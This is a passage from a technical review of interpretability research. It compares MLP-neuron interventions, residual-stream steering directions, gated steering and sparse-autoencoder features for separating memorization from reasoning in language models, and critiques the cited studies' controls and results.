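The most detailed evidence on individual neurons comes from *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026). Wilam followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a programming model, through two trillion tokens of pretraining. For each of 169 Python elements, such as the keyword "for", he identified the 5% of MLP neurons that responded most strongly to it. For 16 of these elements, the grammar fixes what comes next at certain points, so he could also measure how well the model predicted it and how much worse the predictions were without those neurons.

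The predictions stopped improving within the first 4% of training, but the set of neurons kept changing until the end for all 169 elements. Only 14% of the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens were still in the set at two trillion. At the end of training, removing the current set raised the loss by 0.40 more than removing random neurons did. Removing the set from 84 billion tokens raised it by only 0.14 more, with a 95% interval that includes zero, so those neurons had become nearly as unimportant as random ones.

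Wilam checked that this wasn't measurement noise. He drew his test prompts twice, and the two selections of neurons at a single point in training overlapped by 0.84, far more than selections from distant points did. When he inserted artificial cases in which a set suddenly stopped changing, his method detected about 99% of them. The sets also didn't move steadily away from the original, since 57% of the neurons that dropped out of a set returned at some later point, compared with only 17% of the comparison neurons, which were outside the set at the same moment.

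This result may not carry over directly, because knowing Python grammar isn't the same as recalling a training example, and pretraining changes a model far more than a small adapter does. Still, it suggests that the neurons selected in the GPT-2 experiments may not be the ones that matter 10,000 steps later, since Huang and colleagues stopped training while the balance between the two behaviours was probably still shifting. The LLaMA experiments avoid this problem by freezing the pretrained weights, but someone who updates all the weights would have to select the neurons again.

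### The checks side by side

The table includes the checks for specificity as well as those for transfer. No study of memorization and generalization has run all of them.

| Check | What the experimenter does | Artefact it rules out | Who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | changes as many random neurons by the same total amount | general damage | Yavuz's two-step questions; Dong and colleagues on AIME; Huang and colleagues toward memory, but not for LLaMA's colours toward inference |
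| Content-matched control | gives the selected neurons their activations from another question | neurons that contribute the same to every question | Yavuz's two-step questions, for about half of the effect; his capital-city neurons failed |
| Clean questions | applies the same change where the model can't have stored the answer | neurons that any correct answer needs | Zhu and colleagues, mostly; Yan and colleagues found no systematic effect on clean questions |
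| Repeated selection | selects again on redrawn data | an arbitrary choice among duplicate neurons | Wilam (overlap 0.84); Cavus and colleagues fell short of their own standard of 0.7 |
| New wording | rewords the test questions | neurons tied to one phrasing | Yavuz; Dong and colleagues in seven of eight comparisons |
| New seed | repeats the training and keeps the old neurons | an accident of one training run | Huang and colleagues, toward memory |
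| New data | keeps the neurons and changes the stored answers | neurons tied to particular answers | Zhu and colleagues, from one mathematics set to another |
| New task | uses the neurons on a different kind of problem | neurons tied to one task | Huang and colleagues, only from addition to colours and toward memory; Dong and colleagues, with small gains |
| Origin | runs the model without the adapter, or patches in activations from before the training | mistaking the effect of training for something older | Du and colleagues separated the two in small networks; Huang and colleagues compared only sizes |
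| Further training | reuses the neurons or direction on a later version | neurons that have gone out of date | *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, in part; Wilam's old neurons failed |
| Another model | repeats the whole procedure | a quirk of one model | Huang and colleagues in GPT-2 and LLaMA, toward memory; Dong and colleagues within the Qwen3 family; Yan and colleagues for resetting layers in a smaller model, but not for scaling neurons |

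## Choosing between neurons and directions

The selection methods described so far assume that neurons are the right thing to change. The main alternative is to move the residual stream along one or a few directions, without identifying which neurons normally produce that movement.

### How neurons and directions are related

Changing an MLP neuron's activation moves the residual stream along the neuron's fixed output vector. The converse also holds, as *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) points out: adding a multiple of that vector at every token is the same as raising the neuron's activation by a fixed amount. Editing neurons is therefore a restricted kind of directional steering. If an experimenter adds $\delta_i$ to the activation of each neuron $i$ in a set $S$, all in one layer, the result is a single steering vector:

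$$v_S = \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i\, v_i$$

With scaling, $\delta_i$ equals $(c-1)\,a_i$, so the vector changes from prompt to prompt.

Restricting the intervention to individual neurons matters more when the experimenter changes fewer of them. Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 MLP neurons per layer and only 3,584 coordinates, so some combination of all the neurons in a layer can produce almost any direction, but ten neurons can't. If the direction that separates recall from inference were unrelated to any neuron's output vector, as a randomly drawn direction would be, the ten best-aligned neurons in the layer would have a combined cosine of only about 0.2 with it, and about 96% of the push (measured by squared length) would go in other directions.

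This suggests a test that takes little compute. Before any steering, one can compute the steering vector, find the neurons whose output vectors align best with it, and measure how much of it a small group of them can reproduce. A low share suggests that steering neurons will fail but doesn't prove it, because a neuron in an early layer can also act indirectly by changing what later layers compute.

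The size of the push can be a problem too. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B in which a push along one neuron's output vector was equivalent to raising its activation by 37.4, while its average activation on the text was 0.27. Moving the residual stream noticeably through a single neuron can therefore require an activation far outside the neuron's normal range. Large pushes are risky in any direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest push that kept accuracy on a multiplication task within five points was 1% of the residual stream's length.

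### One direction between reasoning and recall

Hong and colleagues computed their direction from the residual stream at the last token of each question. At layer $l$ it is the average for reasoning-intensive questions minus the average for memory-intensive ones:

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{x \in D_R} h^{(l)}(x) - \frac{1}{|D_M|}\sum_{x \in D_M} h^{(l)}(x)$$

They did this for four model families, and in each one the same direction separated the two groups across subjects and in both English and Chinese. Questions that GPT-4o had given higher reasoning scores also tended to lie further along the direction, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B. Programming problems, which need both abilities, fell near the boundary. One of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, supplied questions to both groups, so the benchmark's format can't explain the separation there, though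 differences in subject vocabulary still could.

They steered by adding $\alpha\, r^{(l)}$ to every token of the question at one layer. They used a positive $\alpha$ for reasoning questions and a negative one for memory questions, and tuned its size on validation questions. The table gives accuracy before and after steering. MMLU-Pro-M and MMLU-Pro-R are the memory and reasoning parts of MMLU-Pro, C-Eval-H contains Chinese humanities questions, and MGSM is a multilingual version of GSM8K.

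| Base model | MMLU-Pro-M | PopQA | C-Eval-H | MMLU-Pro-R | GSM8K | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 |
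| OLMo2-7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 26.0 → 28.9 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and never fell. But the questions were already sorted by type, so each one was steered in the way that suited it. An operator would need a classifier to do this for new questions. Tuning the steering strength also makes a drop in accuracy unlikely, whatever the direction represents, because the search can settle on a strength close to zero when steering doesn't help.

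Gemma2-9B gained 15.5 points on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro and, with the push reversed, 12.6 on the memory part, while no model gained more than 6.1 points on any other benchmark. These are base models, not trained to answer questions, so part of the MMLU-Pro gain may come from getting them to answer in the expected form. Repeating the search with a random direction of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from tuning and how much from this particular direction.

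Hong and colleagues also steered 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B got wrong and that fell on the wrong side of the boundary, such as a memory question in the reasoning region. Pushing them to the side that matched GPT-4o's score raised accuracy from 0 to 21%, or about 39 correct answers. But every answer was wrong to begin with, so accuracy could only rise, and replacing each answer with one of the nine others at random would have corrected about 20. Steering therefore probably did help, but by roughly half as much as the 21% suggests.

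Their best evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 templates from GSM8K and generates 50 versions of each by changing the numbers and other details, so a stored answer to the original problem is usually wrong. Pushing toward reasoning improved accuracy on both sets in all four models. Pushing toward recall lowered accuracy on GSM-Symbolic more than on GSM8K, and a weak push ($\alpha = -0.05$) slightly improved accuracy on GSM8K. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models had probably seen some GSM8K questions in training and were answering them partly from memory.

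We would expect this pattern if the direction controlled recall. The evidence would be stronger if the wrong answers on GSM-Symbolic matched the answers to the original problems, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model is recalling old answers or has become worse at arithmetic.

### Adjusting the push to each prompt

Dynamic Mode Steering doesn't need anyone to sort the questions. Zhang (2025), in *Generalization or Memorization*, combines a mean-difference vector with a probe that sets the strength of the push:

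1. Collect prompts likely to trigger recall, such as famous quotations, and prompts that need several steps of reasoning.
2. Sample many answers to each prompt (50, for example) and measure how much they differ from each other, token by token.
3. Label a recall prompt as memorization if its answers are nearly identical, and a reasoning prompt as generalization if its answers vary. Discard the rest.
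4. Train a linear probe on the activations at one layer. For each new input, it gives a memorization score $m$ between 0 and 1.
5. Add the vector $v$ that points from the memorization average to the generalization average, scaled by the score:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, m\, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Zhang compared the method on Llama-3 models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and contrastive decoding, which adjusts a model's predictions by comparing them with a weaker model's. HellaSwag tests how well a model chooses the most plausible ending for a sentence.

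| Model | Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Greedy | 62.1 | 85.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | Contrastive | 64.5 | 86.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | Dynamic Mode Steering | 68.3 | 87.5 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | Greedy | 81.5 | 92.4 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3 70B | Contrastive | 83.1 | 93.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | Dynamic Mode Steering | 86.7 | 94.2 | 74.3 |

The gains are consistent, but it isn't clear that they come from reducing memorization. According to the appendix, the probe's generalization examples came from GSM8K and its memorization examples from TruthfulQA, so the probe could do well just by recognizing mathematics problems. If it does, GSM8K questions should score near 0 and be steered very little, which would make the six-point gain on GSM8K hard to explain.

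The labels have a similar weakness, because answer diversity may measure length and format more than memory. Solutions to word problems are long and can vary in wording even when the reasoning is the same, while a short factual answer looks the same every time.

One of Zhang's examples also shows that accuracy is only loosely related to memorization. A bakery sells 45 muffins on Monday, 15 fewer on Tuesday, and twice Tuesday's number on Wednesday. The baseline mistakenly doubled Monday's number and the steered model got it right, but nothing suggests that the baseline's mistake came from a stored answer.

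### Detecting recall token by token

Word-for-word recall is easier to identify, because the training text is known. Gated Subspace Steering, by Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compares the model with a reference model that is competent in the same domain but has seen less of the text in question. For Pythia, the reference was an early saved version of the same model. The signal at token $t$ is

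$$\omega_t = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", the signal is close to zero at "is", which both models can predict, and high at the digits, which only a model that has memorized the number predicts with confidence. Across twelve combinations of models and datasets, the top 10% of tokens carried between 30% and 89% of the total positive signal, so changing the model's activations at every token would disturb many predictions for little benefit.

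The method looks for two directions at one layer: a probe $u$ that detects recall and a steer $v$ that changes the output. When the probe's response exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the intervention is

$$h_t' = h_t - \beta\,(u \cdot h_t)\,v$$

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the memorized text's log-likelihood with respect to $h_t$. To a first approximation, the intervention lowers this log-likelihood by

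$$\beta \sum_{t \in H} (u \cdot h_t)(g_t \cdot v) = \beta\, u^\top M v, \qquad M = \sum_{t \in H} h_t\, g_t^\top$$

where $H$ contains the tokens with a positive signal. The researchers choose $u$ and $v$ to make this as large as possible, while fixing the average squared response of $u$ on the other tokens so that the gate doesn't open everywhere. A standard matrix decomposition gives the exact solution without any training. The reference model is needed only for this preparation, not while the steered model runs.

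The formula for the intervention looks much like an MLP neuron, with the probe in place of $k_i$, the threshold in place of the function $f$, and the steer in place of $v_i$. In effect, the method adds one artificial neuron whose two vectors the researchers have fitted to the task, instead of choosing among the neurons that training produced. Although the method's name refers to a subspace, the main results use a single pair of directions, and using more pairs gave a worse trade-off when the researchers wanted to preserve the model's other abilities.

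They compared the method with ways of switching off selected neurons or weights. The table shows the share of test passages that Pythia still reproduced exactly (40 tokens after a 32-token prompt) and its perplexity on other text. The Pythia experiments use a variant that subtracts the corresponding matrix for low-signal tokens instead of limiting the probe's response to them.

| Method | What it changes | Pythia-2.8B: reproduced | Pythia-2.8B: perplexity | Pythia-6.9B: reproduced | Pythia-6.9B: perplexity |
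|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 52.87% | 21.75 | 89.31% | 19.46 |
| Hard Concrete | neurons | 44.55% | 21.35 | 87.55% | 17.56 |
| Slimming | neurons | 14.46% | 23.41 | 33.46% | 18.90 |
| Act | neurons | 14.46% | 24.43 | 30.30% | 18.34 |
| Dura | weights | 6.93% | 35.49 | 14.65% | 23.34 |
| Balanced Subnet | weights | 5.94% | 31.52 | 86.73% | 17.15 |
| Gated Subspace Steering | one gated direction | 6.93% | 28.26 | 6.96% | 29.15 |

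On Pythia-2.8B, steering suppressed recall about as well as the best weight-based methods and did less damage to the model. On Pythia-6.9B, it suppressed recall the most but raised perplexity by 50%, while Act left 30% of passages reproducible and didn't raise perplexity. The methods trade off suppression and damage differently, so the table doesn't show that a direction works better than neurons at the same level of damage.

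The contrast is sharper on TinyMem, a benchmark of small models built to study memorization. In arithmetic models trained on noisy data, steering removed all recall and barely changed accuracy, from 97.00% to 96.98%. Hard Concrete, Slimming and Act also removed all recall but cut accuracy to between 60% and 75%. In a language model trained on noisy data, though, several neuron methods removed all recall and left perplexity at about 57, while steering raised perplexity from 58 to 63. When a trigger in the prompt called up the stored text, steering eliminated the language model's recall, while most neuron methods left it at 100%. This comparison is the most relevant to Huang and colleagues' addition task, because their number pairs also work as triggers.

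### What the gate adds

The researchers measured the gate's contribution by removing it and applying the same correction at every token. On the small language models, recall was zero with or without the gate, but perplexity was 2.4 to 4.1 points lower with it.

Steering fewer tokens may itself explain part of this. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) decided at random whether to steer each token and kept most of the behavioural effect with less loss of fluency. Its tasks weren't about memorization, but its method suggests a useful control for any gate, which is to check whether the result gets worse when the gate opens equally often at random positions.

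A gate can also open on text that the model hasn't memorized. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K problems until it repeated many of the training answers. During steering, the gate opened at least once in every memorized answer and in all 166 new problems that the model had solved correctly. Steering reduced the share of memorized answers that the model reproduced from 99.7% to 53.8%, but it also made 21.5% of the correct solutions wrong. When the gate required two consecutive tokens above the threshold, 4.9% of the correct solutions became wrong, but the model still reproduced 84.8% of the memorized answers.

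The same trade-off appears with private data. The team mixed three copies of each fictional customer record into the fine-tuning data, and the model could then reproduce 77% of the records in full. Strong steering cut this to 1%, but also cut the model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 61% to 22%. With eight copies of each record, the model still reproduced 84% under the same steering. These results are much less favourable than those from TinyMem, and they come from a larger and more recent model.

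Counting only exact matches can also overstate how well steering works. In Pythia-2.8B, weak steering reduced exact reproduction from 53.5% to 24.8%, but the share of outputs that were very similar but not exact rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Finally, a threshold set on one kind of text can open the gate more or less often on another. One set to open the gate on 10% of tokens in web-like text opened it on 3.8% of tokens in answers full of numbers and 12.7% in dialogue instructions.

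### Directions from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each vector. These directions are called features, and many seem to correspond to recognizable concepts. An experimenter can steer the model by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream.

*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* tested activation steering on book openings that Gemma 2 9B had memorized. The study included 100 runs with randomly chosen features. Strong steering reduced recall, but the choice of feature made little difference. The loss of fluency depended on the layer.

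This is closer to a random control than to a demonstration that the features encode memory. Chen and colleagues found that random noise in the first layer disrupts recall of memorized text more than other output, and random features may do the same.

Features also need individually tuned steering strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that features differ a lot in how much steering they need for the same effect. This amount was partly predictable from how crowded the dictionary is around a feature and how closely the feature's direction matches its neighbours (rank correlations of up to 0.55 in size), but less so in deep layers. Pretrained autoencoders also exist for only a few model families, including LLaMA 3.1 and Gemma 2 (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*).

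### The case for neurons

The best argument for MLP neurons comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small parts of a model that are enough to reproduce a behaviour. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, as in choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They kept a set $C$ of components, set everything else to its average, and measured the difference $m$ between the logits of the right and wrong verb. The circuit's faithfulness is

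$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when every component has its average value. A perfect circuit scores 1, and removing it should leave nothing of the behaviour.

In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of about 200 MLP neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures, counting a neuron separately at each token position. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features had to be about the same size. When the researchers ranked components by integrated gradients, circuits made from coordinates of the MLP's output vector needed about 100 times as many components as circuits made from neuron activations. They suggest this is because the MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately. This property also distinguishes MLP neurons from the hidden-state coordinates that Huang and colleagues shift.

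Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds "the capital of the state containing Dallas". Of 257 neurons with large estimated effects, they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that prepare the model to name a capital. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state.

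Scaling the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 by a factor between 0 and 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This neuron affects the kind of answer the model gives rather than one fact, as an experimenter would want from a neuron used to choose between recall and inference. But nobody has yet found a neuron that switches the model between recall and inference, and in the agreement and capitals tasks the model has only one sensible way to answer.

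Neurons are also easier to inspect than directions. A researcher can read the text that activates a neuron most, look at the words it promotes, and discard the neuron if it seems to serve another purpose. A mean-difference vector contains everything that differs on average between two sets of prompts, including unintended differences.

Feng and colleagues tested whether removing such unwanted parts helps by steering LLaMA2-7B-Chat on BoolQ through the 128-entry output of one attention head. Accuracy was 70.52% without steering, 71.56% and 73.70% with two existing methods that steer whole components, and 74.53% when they changed only the 84th entry. The scores are consistent with a test of 3,270 questions, in which case changing the single entry gave 27 more correct answers than the better existing method. Some of that lead may be luck, because the entry was the best of 32 they sampled. Changing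 four helpful entries raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones undid part of the gain.

Feng and colleagues used this to build AUSteer, a method that changes at most 100 entries. It ranks each entry by the share of matched pairs in which its activation is higher (or lower) for the good example, so it uses the pairing, unlike Huang and colleagues' ranking. It then scales the selected entries up or down in proportion to that share. The rule mishandles negative activations. If an entry is −1 in good examples and −2 in bad ones, the rule scales it up, making it more negative and so more like a bad example. Even so, AUSteer beat methods that change hundreds or thousands of entries on tests of common sense, mathematics and open-ended writing. The tests didn't include memorization, and many of the entries are coordinates of a component's output, not MLP neurons.

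### The case against neurons

Many neurons can carry the same information. Yavuz found that a model can have several separate groups of neurons that are each enough to flip an answer, so suppressing one group may leave another intact. This is less of a problem for a direction in the residual stream, because the contributions of duplicate neurons with similar output vectors add up along it.

Intervening on MLP neurons also misses what attention heads contribute. An attention head can write "crimson" into the residual stream without any MLP neuron taking part. Shifting the residual stream can act on that contribution, while shifting MLP neurons can only compensate for it.

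However, a direction may combine several mechanisms that happen to differ between the two sets of prompts, so it does not prove that a single mechanism is responsible. Directions also need to be checked and updated as much as neurons do, because further training can change both.

### Which one to use

| Aim | Where to start | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which parts of the model favour recall | MLP neurons, ranked by their effect on the answer | one can inspect and test each neuron separately |
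| Audit suspicious benchmark answers | a few MLP neurons behind a gate | Yan and colleagues' gate stayed closed on most new questions |
| Shift a model's general reliance on reasoning or recall | one residual-stream direction | Hong and colleagues found gains across four model families |
| Suppress word-for-word recall while a model runs | a gated direction | the gate limits damage to other text, though not always enough |
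| Steer a recognizable concept | a sparse-autoencoder feature | only where a pretrained autoencoder exists |

Shifting selected hidden-state coordinates is harder to recommend for any of these aims, since it only adds the mean-difference vector with the other coordinates set to zero. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that this trimming may still reduce side effects, but the experimenter should check by comparing it with the full vector.

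A plain instruction, such as "Use only the facts in the story", is also worth trying. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared prompting with steering for personality, sentiment and language features. Prompting did better overall. Steering matched or beat it only for the broadest behaviours, and its results varied more between domains. Choosing between memory and the prompt is a fairly broad behaviour, so steering may do better there than on finer distinctions, but an instruction takes almost no effort to test.

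The evidence for choosing between neurons and directions is mostly indirect. The TinyMem and Pythia experiments are the only ones here that compare a direction with neuron methods on memorization, and they cover only word-for-word recall. Hong and colleagues and Yan and colleagues studied similar questions with different models, prompts and measures of success, so their gains can't be compared. Dynamic Mode Steering's main experiments have no neuron baseline. None of these studies uses MLP neurons to steer a model on Vicky's puzzle or the four-number addition, or compares Huang and colleagues' selected coordinates with the full vector.

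That last comparison would be easy to run, because setting the share of coordinates to 100% in Huang and colleagues' rule gives the full vector. A complete test would use the same matched pairs to find MLP neurons, selected coordinates and a full direction, and would include a random direction as a baseline. It would apply each at a range of strengths, matched by how much they disturb the model's predictions on ordinary text. Plotting the flip rate against that disturbance, separately for shifts toward inference and toward memory, would show which of the four changes the answer with the least disturbance.
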